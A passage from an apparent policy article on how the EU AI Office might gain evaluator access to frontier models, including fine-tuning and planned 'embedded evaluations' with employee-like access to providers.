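There is also no clear precedent from other governments. In their January 2026 survey of evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters and details of known weaknesses. They give no example of a government body fine-tuning a closed model. The AI Office may therefore have to work out many of the practical arrangements itself.

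The AI Office has begun to build some of the needed capacity. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In an open letter, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their models.

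On 27 November, the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access would be appropriate, how long it should last, and how to resolve disputes about its scope. An evaluator with such access could run a recovery test on the provider's own machines if they were also allowed to fine-tune the model.
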